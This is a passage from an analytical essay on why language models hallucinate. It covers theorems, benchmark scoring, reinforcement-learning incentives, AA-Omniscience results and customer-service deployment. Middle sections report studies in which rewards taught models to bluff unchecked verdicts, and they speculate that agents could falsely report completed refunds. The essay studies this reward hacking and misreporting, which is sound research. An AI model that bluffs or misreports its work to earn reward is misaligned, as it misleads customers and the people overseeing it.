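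This fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since most capitals appear many times in training text, whereas an ordinary person's date of death may appear in only one obituary. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in Nature, reports that follow-up experiments largely corroborate the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration. It also notes that made-up references are a notorious kind of hallucination, even though a typical article title should appear many times because authors publicise their work. This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum, but it means that missing facts can't be the whole explanation.

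### Causes other than missing facts

Kalai and colleagues suggest that false references come from a poor model, meaning one that represents something badly even though the training text covers it. Unlike a database of titles, a neural network doesn't store each title exactly. Their clearest example is counting letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. More documents about the word would not have helped, because language models receive text as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the individual letters hard to identify. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

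An unfamiliar prompt can also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which a model may confuse with a more common question about which material is heavier. Other errors occur because the answer is too hard to compute, as when a model is asked to decrypt a message without the key. Finally, they drop the assumption that the training text is free of errors and acknowledge that base models also copy mistakes from it, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Post-training reduces some of these.

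### A company's own facts

If the training text lacks a retailer's returns policy altogether, the model is in much the same position as with an unseen birthday.

The resemblance has limits, because the theorem assumes that the questions people ask come from the same distribution as the questions in the training data. Even Kalai and colleagues call this assumption "unrealistic", though they expect error rates to be higher when it fails. Customers' questions about an unpublished policy are not a sample from the training distribution, so extending the theorem to private policies is an inference. It seems a safe one to me­—

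no training method can recover a fact from text that lacks it—but the 20% figure doesn't carry over.

Policies are also easier to guess than birthdays. Suppose the only plausible return periods are 14, 30, 60 and 90 days. Then there are three wrong answers and two valid responses, so |V|/|E| is 2/3. Even if the model did no better than a coin toss on the Is-It-Valid test, the bound would guarantee only an error rate of at least 33% minus δ, although a blind guess among four equally common periods is wrong 75% of the time. The bound guarantees nothing for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the customer can return her headphones. A separate theorem for questions where abstaining is not an option guarantees an error rate of at least one half if the model can't tell the two answers apart.

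When a model guesses, it tends to give answers that are common in its training text. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) cites a finding that models answered Arabic prompts with Western items such as ravioli and whiskey. Similarly, a shop with an unusual policy should expect a model to state the usual one instead, which will sound right to both customers and staff.

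Post-trained assistants have guessed when they could have abstained, although none of the above proves that they will. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. None searched the web, and each made up an expansion, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and the name of an investment fund. Newer models may do better on this question, but a company's internal abbreviations pose the same problem.

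The training text may also contain an outdated policy, a problem that *A practical risk framework for large language model use* mentions too. Repetition makes this problem worse. If a hundred coupon sites copied the retailer's old 30-day limit for electronics, that limit is far from a singleton, and the model will probably reproduce it reliably. The theorem doesn't cover this error because it assumes that the training text is true.

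The training text may contain several versions of a shop's policy, from the shop's own page, a reseller, a foreign branch and an angry review. If 70% of the mentions give 30 days and 30% give 60, a base model fits the text best by producing the two figures in roughly those proportions. The correct figure has no advantage unless something in the text marks it as more reliable. Fine-tuning the model on the correct policy is not a simple fix, because training on new facts can eventually raise the hallucination rate.

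### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some proponents of grounding go further and argue that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Several proofs appear to support them. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use Cantor's diagonal argument. They list all the models in question, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to s₀ differs from what h₀ outputs, the answer to s₁ differs from what h₁ outputs, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one input. A variation on the argument makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

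The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on a returns desk. Xu and colleagues construct the correct answers specifically so that the models get them wrong, and nothing suggests that a retailer's policy has this structure. Their definition also allows only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the question has another answer. Infinitely many errors can also still be very rare, a possibility that *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) examines. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a more practical example, which is predicting whether a piece of code will ever stop running. No program can do this correctly in every case, but that limit doesn't apply to counting the days since a purchase.

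*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies a setting closer to the way language models learn, in which a model sees only valid examples from an unknown language. As the examples accumulate, the model should come to produce only valid new texts (consistency) and be able to produce all of them (breadth). The paper proves that for most collections of possible languages, a large class of models, including next-token predictors, can't do both. A model can be consistent if it gives up breadth, in the extreme case by repeating one valid sentence forever. It can also achieve both if its training includes invalid examples labelled as such, which post-training can supply. A support agent has little use for breadth in this sense, because it needs to answer customers' questions, not produce every true sentence.

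*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows that a language model cannot avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration, which an earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had seemed to allow. The paper defines innovation as the probability that a model outputs a statement absent from its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, and a larger training set does not by itself solve the problem.

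The framework's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. Under those conditions, any new statement is a guess and probably false. But the second assumption doesn't hold for multiplication, which has rules that let a model work out 347 × 28 without having seen the answer. The framework also keeps the prompt fixed, so it doesn't describe an agent that has just received the returns policy in its prompt.

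Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Strictly, even a base model would make no errors if it perfectly matched an error-free training distribution, but that would take an impossible amount of data. As a counterexample, they describe a system that looks up answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

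This refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate, but it is less reassuring about useful systems. The database recognises the questions it can answer by matching them exactly, whereas customers phrase the same question in hundreds of ways and leave out details. An agent that handles such questions has to judge whether it has enough information to answer, and that judgement can be wrong. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable in open settings like this.

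A system that always abstains never hallucinates, so *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. Imamura proves that in some formal domains no program can avoid false answers and still answer every question in certain well-defined sets. One such set consists of all the statements that a sufficiently powerful system of arithmetic can prove or disprove. The limit doesn't apply to domains where a fixed procedure settles every question, and a written returns policy with clear dates and categories is much closer to those. The retailer's problem with abstention is more ordinary, since every "I don't know" sends a customer to a member of staff.

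The word "calibration" causes confusion in this debate because researchers use it in different senses. Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated if it matches the probabilities of texts in the training distribution, and they conclude that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat confident hallucination as a failure of calibration and want developers to train models to be better calibrated. They distinguish four kinds of calibration, and the relevant one here is whether a model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be correct.

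A base model can match its training text well and still produce false statements. For a birthday it has never seen, it matches the text as well as it can by giving each of 365 dates the same probability. Software then picks one date, and the reader sees it stated as fact, with no sign that the other 364 were just as likely. The even spread is evidence that the model lacks the fact, and post-training could in principle teach the model to output "I don't know" whenever that spread occurs.

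## Why later training leaves models guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers often push models towards guessing because the tests they use to compare models give no credit for abstaining.

### Why guessing wins on most tests

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Search tools don't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

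Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks score abstention. Nine of them (GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and HLE) grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Three of the nine use language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, but the rubric suggests that "I don't know" could score below a "fair" reply that contains a hallucination.

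Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

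The survey covers how benchmarks grade answers but doesn't establish how much the grading changes models. A benchmark score doesn't adjust a model's parameters directly, but it matters because developers choose training methods and model versions partly by score. This is plausible, though Kalai and colleagues don't measure it. The connection is more direct in reinforcement learning on maths and code, where the training reward is often one for a correct answer and zero for anything else.

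### Penalties that make abstaining worthwhile

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the test's instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero. A model that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points by answering. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, turns this into p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

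Suppose the retailer's raw agent is 70% confident that the customer can return her headphones.

| Target t | Penalty for an error | Average score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

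A retailer could set the target, t, from its costs. If a correct automatic reply saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs $45 on average, an error costs nine times what a correct answer saves, so t should be 0.9. For questions about opening hours, where an error might cost only $5, t could be 0.5. General benchmarks can't tailor targets this way because nobody knows in advance where a model will be used. Kalai and colleagues accept somewhat arbitrary targets as long as the instructions state them, because a single model can then do well at every target by adjusting how often it answers.

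The penalty changes the incentive but doesn't make the model's confidence accurate. An agent that is 95% confident in a made-up policy will state it at any of these targets.

### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

A simple example shows why reinforcement learning can worsen calibration, as it did in GPT-4. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and nothing in the question indicates which is right. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. Under a reward of one point per correct answer, a model that picks A and B in those proportions scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while a model that always picks A scores 0.60. So reinforcement learning pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still wrong 40% of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model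 from its starting point, which reduces the distortion.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* describes poorer calibration as a tradeoff of post-training that reduces hallucination, so it isn't always a bad sign. It is harmful when a model keeps answering but its probabilities no longer indicate which answers are doubtful.

Some of the lost information seems to survive inside the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained three open models purely for accuracy, which often weakened the models' own confidence signals. But a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could still separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, once the researchers had refitted it to the trained model. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that after reinforcement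 learning had taught a model to give false verdicts on logic puzzles, a probe they had fitted before the training could still read the true ones.

### Whether reasoning training helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and researchers disagree about whether this training increases or reduces hallucination.

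The clearest evidence of harm comes from questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 maths problems, with no reward for refusing. They also made unsolvable versions of such problems, for example by deleting a necessary number. After training, none of the models refused more than 2% of the unsolvable problems in a human-checked test set. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded refusals on those, three models refused between 73% and 90% of the test problems, but the smallest refused only 1%.

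This remedy reduced accuracy, mostly by zero to five percentage points on solvable problems and by up to ten on a small set of competition problems. The retrained models also refused more unanswerable factual questions, including 99% of them in one case. That result is hard to judge because all five sets of answerable questions were maths, so a model that refused every factual question would have done just as well.

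Later training can also make tool use less reliable. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that need a tool, such as the current time in a named village, without supplying one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made up a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases. Reinforcement learning on tool use raised this to 41.4% when the model called tools directly, and to 90.2% when it had to reason first. Training on maths problems without tools also raised the rate.

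Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase, but their comparison doesn't fully isolate it. The model that reasoned first also learned far more from the training. Its task score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the model that called tools directly. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much the training changed each model. Results also depended heavily on the choice of model. Qwen3-8B made up tools in only 5.4% of the same cases with its reasoning mode on, up from 4.1% with it off.

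Instructing the worst model not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide lowered its hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference tuning on honest and fabricated responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the task score fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

Results on ordinary factual questions are more mixed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning generally reduced hallucination. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning increased it, as did distillation alone (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports more false statements within the reasoning when the reward depends only on the final outcome, and proposes rewarding the factual accuracy of each step. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports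 growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more but describes the question as unsettled for models with complete post-training.

These findings are easier to reconcile if reasoning has two effects. It can correct mistakes in working, as when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" and counted the Ds. But it can't supply a missing fact or tool, and if training never rewards stopping, the model learns to keep going anyway. None of these experiments tested this interpretation directly. Reasoning training need not eliminate abstention, since the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA. The worst results also come from small open models that academics trained in 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial assistants.

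### Features for known and unknown names

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it declines to answer. They broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a recognizable concept, and estimated how the features influence one another.

One of their test questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model. When the researchers ran the model as if it were a base model, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". In the usual assistant format, it apologized and said that it couldn't find a record of him.

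The difference came largely from a group of "can't answer" features. These appear to be active by default in conversations with an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. For example, a question about Michael Jordan activates the features for familiar people, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

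The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Activating the "known" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it express uncertainty. But the changes had to be large, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, so the account is incomplete.

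The model misfires when it recognizes a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

A well-known retailer could have the same problem. Its name may appear on thousands of web pages that never mention its time limit for returning electronics. A raw agent might therefore treat a question about that limit as familiar and invent an answer, though it would decline the same question about an obscure shop. The study did not test retailers or policies, so this is a guess based on one older model and a handful of questions.

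### When the reward is a resolved request

Customer service adds a pressure to guess that benchmarks lack. Suppose a company judges its agent by the share of conversations that end without a member of staff. Passing the headphones question to staff then counts as a failure, while answering "Yes, you have 30 days" counts as a success, at least until the shop refuses the return. A wrong answer on a benchmark scores no better than an abstention, but here a wrong answer that the customer believes can score as well as a correct one. A correct "no" may score worse if it leads to an argument.

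The experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov come closest to this situation. They asked models whether short Python programs were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input that made the program fail, which software could check. Or it could answer "correct", which earned a reward without any check, even when the program was buggy. If the unchecked claim always pays b, and the checked answer pays r but succeeds only with probability p, bluffing pays more on average when

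b > p · r

This rule, with p measured before training, predicted the results fairly well. Models ended up bluffing nearly every time in runs where the checked answer's average reward was far enough below the bluff's, but in no run where it was higher. In some runs where it was only slightly lower, the models avoided this outcome because they got better at the checked task before bluffing took over. Rewarding the checked answer too much caused a different error. When its average reward was three times the bluff's, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

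If an agent receives the same reward for "I have refunded your order" whether or not the refund went through, then r equals b, and the false report earns a higher average reward whenever a real refund can fail. Applying this reasoning to customer service is conjecture. Researchers have found that rewards without credit for abstaining can nearly eliminate refusals in small models, and that rewarding unchecked claims can teach models to bluff on code and logic puzzles. None of these studies involved training an agent on resolved customer requests.

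Most companies also don't train the model they deploy. They write its instructions and choose between versions, so a resolution target would affect its behavior through those choices. Anysphere's support bot invented a policy instead of passing the question on. That fits the conjecture, but missing information alone could explain it.

### Training models to abstain

Since rewards can teach models to guess, several groups have tried using them to teach models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

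Later results are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues used an existing method, TruthRL, to retrain models with different abstention rewards, and the share of questions the models answered barely changed. Bottman and Oblomkov saw the opposite problem on grade-school maths. Their model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, but when the reward for abstaining was too high, it answered at most a fifth of the problems. It must have abstained on many problems it could have solved.

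Many of these methods generate several responses to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Raising the penalty for errors and lowering the reward for correct answers by the same amount reduces the score of every attempted answer equally. If every response in the group is an attempt, the average falls by that amount too, and training reinforces the same answers as before. The model therefore has to abstain occasionally by chance before training can make abstention more common.

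Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured both the gains and the costs with Qwen3-14B. They used a scoring rule equivalent to the confidence targets above, with t set to 0.65 and 0.85. Besides four versions of reinforcement learning, they tried leaving the answering model alone and deciding afterwards whether to show each answer. One filter used the model's own estimate that its answer was true, adjusted on a separate set of questions. A "learned selector" was a second component trained to predict whether answers were correct. The results per 100 trivia questions, averaged over the two targets and rounded, were:

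| Method | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the target | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 22 | 6 | 72 |
| Filter using the model's own confidence | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Learned selector | 26 | 4 | 69 |

Reinforcement learning removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers and about half of the correct ones. The selector kept more correct answers with fewer errors. No change to the reinforcement-learning recipe improved results consistently across repeated runs. Automatic grading overstated the error counts for every method because it rejected answers that differed from the reference wording. In a partial review, Terven and colleagues found that 40 responses marked wrong were correct, but correcting them barely changed the selector's advantage.

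Zhang and colleagues offer a reason why separate selection works so well. They compared TruthRL, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error (a confidence target of 0.5), with a method that samples several answers and abstains when their meanings disagree. At the same answer rate, the original model had got about 84% of the questions that each method declined to answer wrong. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, but only because training had also improved its answers. Training for accuracy alone and then selecting answers with a probe gave an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, although TruthRL had the lower rate in some individual comparisons. Separate selection also lets a company change the threshold without retraining the model.

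The gains did not carry over well to other questions. Terven and colleagues set up the filter and the selector on one collection of trivia questions and applied them unchanged to another, NQ-Open. The selector's error rate among the answers it showed rose from 14.5% to 43.0%, and every method, including all the reinforcement-learning versions, scored worse than a system that always abstains. Both collections contain short factual questions in English. A retailer's questions about refunds and order histories differ far more from both collections than the collections differ from each other, so the retailer would have to set and test the threshold on its own cases.

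## How often current models state falsehoods

Terven and colleagues' selector was wrong in 43% of the answers it showed, so the share of all questions that ended in a wrong answer was lower. Published "hallucination rates" also differ in whether they are calculated over answers given or over all questions, so one model can have two very different rates that are both correct.

### Several rates with one name

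Suppose a model gets 100 factual questions. It answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and it declines the other 30.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 10/100 | 10% |
| Wrong answers among the answers given | 10/70 | 14% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 10/40 | 25% |

A company can use the 10% figure to estimate how many false statements its agent will make in a month. The 14% figure is the chance that an answer a customer has just received is false. The 25% figure measures how often the model answers anyway when it doesn't have the right answer, but not how often it lacks the right answer.

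Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The first answered 75% of all questions incorrectly, and the second 26%. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, the first gave a wrong answer to 99% and the second to 33%, and they declined to answer the rest.

People who report on benchmarks sometimes misstate what a hallucination rate measures. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, a news article, describes it as a share of all answers, but gives one model an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which would add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so about 40% of all its responses were wrong.

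Summarization tests use another rate, the share of summaries that contain a claim the source text doesn't support. The tester gives the model the text and checks the summary only against that text, not against the facts, so a model with a poor memory for facts can do well.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The largest set of recent figures on answers from memory comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. An agent built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. The models answer without search or any other tool.

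Most business agents can look things up, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement argues that testing a model's memory is still useful because the model has to know what to look for. A programmer who asks about "MCP" usually means the Model Context Protocol, and a model that expands the letters as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

Version 1.1 came out in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, along with 600 that it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, which left 3,000. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each response with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If c, i, p and n are the shares of responses with these four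 labels, then

accuracy = c

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + n)

net score = 100 × (c − i)

The four shares add up to 1, so the middle formula's denominator is 1 − c, the share of questions the model didn't get right. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0.

This ranking subtracts as many points for an error as it adds for a correct answer, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. A retailer with a target of 0.9 would want a much more cautious model than the one at the top.

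Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of the questions, so a company can run part of the test itself. When version 1.1 came out, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results. The difference between the two numbers is the share of wrong answers:

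79 − 67 = 12

So out of 100 questions, the model answers about 79 correctly and 12 wrongly, and it declines or only partly answers the other 9. Its hallucination rate by the benchmark's definition is

12 / (100 − 79) ≈ 57%

Both inputs are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. The same method reproduces the published net score of the previous model, Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for that model on the older question set. Those figures imply that 23.8% of its responses were wrong and that its net score was 43.4, which rounds to the 43 listed on the leaderboard at the time.

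Claude Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to about one in eight hard questions, not 57% of them. The 57% figure is how often it gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, when it doesn't have the right one.

Two settings of Google's Gemini 4 family, Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Their accuracy can't be very close to Fable 5.2's, because Fable has the three best net scores (67, 65 and 64, at different effort settings), and a model with a 4% hallucination rate would rank among them if its accuracy were much above 66%. These Gemini models give wrong answers to between 1% and 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable.

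A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is capable, because a model that knows little can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third with a rate of 8%. MiniCPM5-1B, which is even smaller, had the lowest rate on the older question set, at 1%.

Which profile a company should prefer depends on what its errors cost. Take the retailer from the discussion of confidence targets, which saves $5 with each correct automatic answer, and suppose that a cautious model has a hallucination rate of 4% and an accuracy of 50%. (The 50% is an assumption for the sake of the example.) Per 100 questions:

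| | Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Declined or partial | 9 | 48 |
| Value if an error costs $5 | $335 | $240 |
| Value if an error costs $45 | −$145 | $160 |

The two models break even when an error costs $14.50. If the cautious model got only 30% right, the break-even cost would be about $27. So Fable would suit a tool that helps staff find product information, where someone who knows the field reads the answer before using it, while the cautious model would suit an agent that talks to customers about refunds. A third option is to run Fable and withhold its doubtful answers, but that works only if its confidence separates the 79 right answers from the 12 wrong ones.

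Customers probably won't get the version of Fable that leads the table, either. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page, the model takes almost four minutes to begin its answer at its maximum effort setting, which is too slow for live chat. Lowering the effort reduces accuracy only slightly on this test, and the "high" setting still gets 77%. But most shops will be tempted by models that are cheaper as well as faster, and an overall ranking of the best models is a poor guide to those.

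It is also a poor guide to any one field. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 was the most reliable model on business questions, and Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable on law.

### Changes since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score just above zero. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 40 on the same questions, 7 points above the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-6 Astra then scored 44 before version 1.1 replaced the question set.

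Most of this gain came from more correct answers. Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of 48% and a net score just above zero, so it must have answered roughly a third of the questions correctly and a little under a third wrongly. Ten months later, Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly and 24% wrongly. Wrong answers had become less common, but the hallucination rate had risen to 73%. Judged by that rate alone, Anthropic's best models would seem to be getting worse. The rate rose because they were declining a smaller share of the questions they couldn't answer, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

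The same thing happened between individual releases. Fable 5.1 was 1.8 points more accurate than Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 9 points higher, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score. In July, Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points of accuracy over Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This is roughly what one would expect if developers still choose models largely by accuracy, although the benchmark can't show why they made their choices.

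By contrast, the hallucination rate of Google's models fell. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which puts it at around 80% or higher. Gemini 4's 4% comes from version 1.1 of the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those from the earlier version. This matters for small differences, but a change of questions is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 70 points, so most of the drop presumably comes from the models.

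For the same reason, the 23-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's 44 and Fable 5.2's 67 is not a reliable measure of improvement. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the easy questions were removed, so an easier test probably doesn't explain the higher score. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from improvement and how much from the new and corrected questions.

Among open-weight models, Artificial Analysis found a strong positive correlation between parameter count and accuracy, but larger models weren't always more reliable. In the November 2025 results, Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on net score because it guessed less.

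### Answers based on supplied documents

Business agents usually work from documents, so their faithfulness to those documents matters more than their recall of facts. The public evidence on faithfulness is older and more limited.

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite tests four things with 3,513 examples and a further private set. Aigazine's *Google's Gemini 3 Pro Leads AI Rankings* gives the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, which led the suite when it came out in late 2025:

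| Part of the suite | Score |
|---|---|
| Questions answered with a search tool | 83.8 |
| Questions answered from memory | 76.4 |
| Answers based on a long document | 69.0 |
| Questions about images | 46.1 |

According to Google, the model made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor when using search and 35% fewer when answering from memory. The error rate therefore fell from about 36% to 16% with search, and from about 36% to 24% without it.

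The score of 69.0 is the most relevant to a returns desk. It shows that the leading model of a year ago often failed to give an adequate answer when it was given the relevant text. Google has released several newer generations since. An answer also fails if it is faithful to the document but doesn't deal with the request, so the score doesn't mean that 31% of the answers contained something made up. The higher score for memory doesn't show that documents make a model worse, because the parts use different questions.

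Vectara, which sells software for searching company documents, runs a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarizing texts. In late 2025 it switched to a larger and harder set of texts to challenge models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Rates from before and after the change are therefore as hard to compare as those from the two versions of AA-Omniscience.

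A rate per summary also depends on how much the model writes. Suppose each sentence has a 1% chance of containing an unsupported claim, independently of the others. Then about 5% of five-sentence summaries will contain at least one, compared with about 18% of twenty-sentence summaries. A terse model can therefore rank above a thorough one even if its sentences are no more reliable. Some of the differences between models' scores may also come from errors by the separate model that checks the summaries.

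Some newer tests fail an entire task over one material hallucination. Artificial Analysis runs a 120-task version of a legal benchmark by the software company Harvey, in which judges compare each document an agent produces with the task's sources. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the document meets every other requirement. GDP.pdf, a test by Surge AI, covers 4,592 pages of professional documents. As Artificial Analysis runs it, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, but the judging model is given only the answer and one criterion at a time, not the source document. An answer that meets every criterion could therefore pass even if it also includes a fee that isn't in the source.

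None of these rates was measured in long conversations. AA-Omniscience consists of isolated questions, and GDP.pdf allows one reply per task. In customer service, an early false statement may lead to others later in the conversation. Artificial Analysis also runs τ³-Banking, a simulated support desk where agents must search a large knowledge base. Fable 5.1 scored 9 points higher on it than Fable 5, but the score measures whether the agent resolves the customer's request, and an agent can do that while telling the customer something untrue.

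### From hard public questions to a shop's own rules

Premise 3 of the case against raw deployment is that better general models alone will not make invented facts rare enough. AA-Omniscience overstates in some ways, and understates in others, how often models state falsehoods when answering ordinary customer questions.

The Artificial Analysis test overstates how often models get well-known public facts wrong, because it leaves out the questions that most models answer correctly. A model that is wrong on 12% of the remaining questions should be wrong much less often when a customer asks something like whether Bluetooth headphones work with a phone that has no headphone socket.

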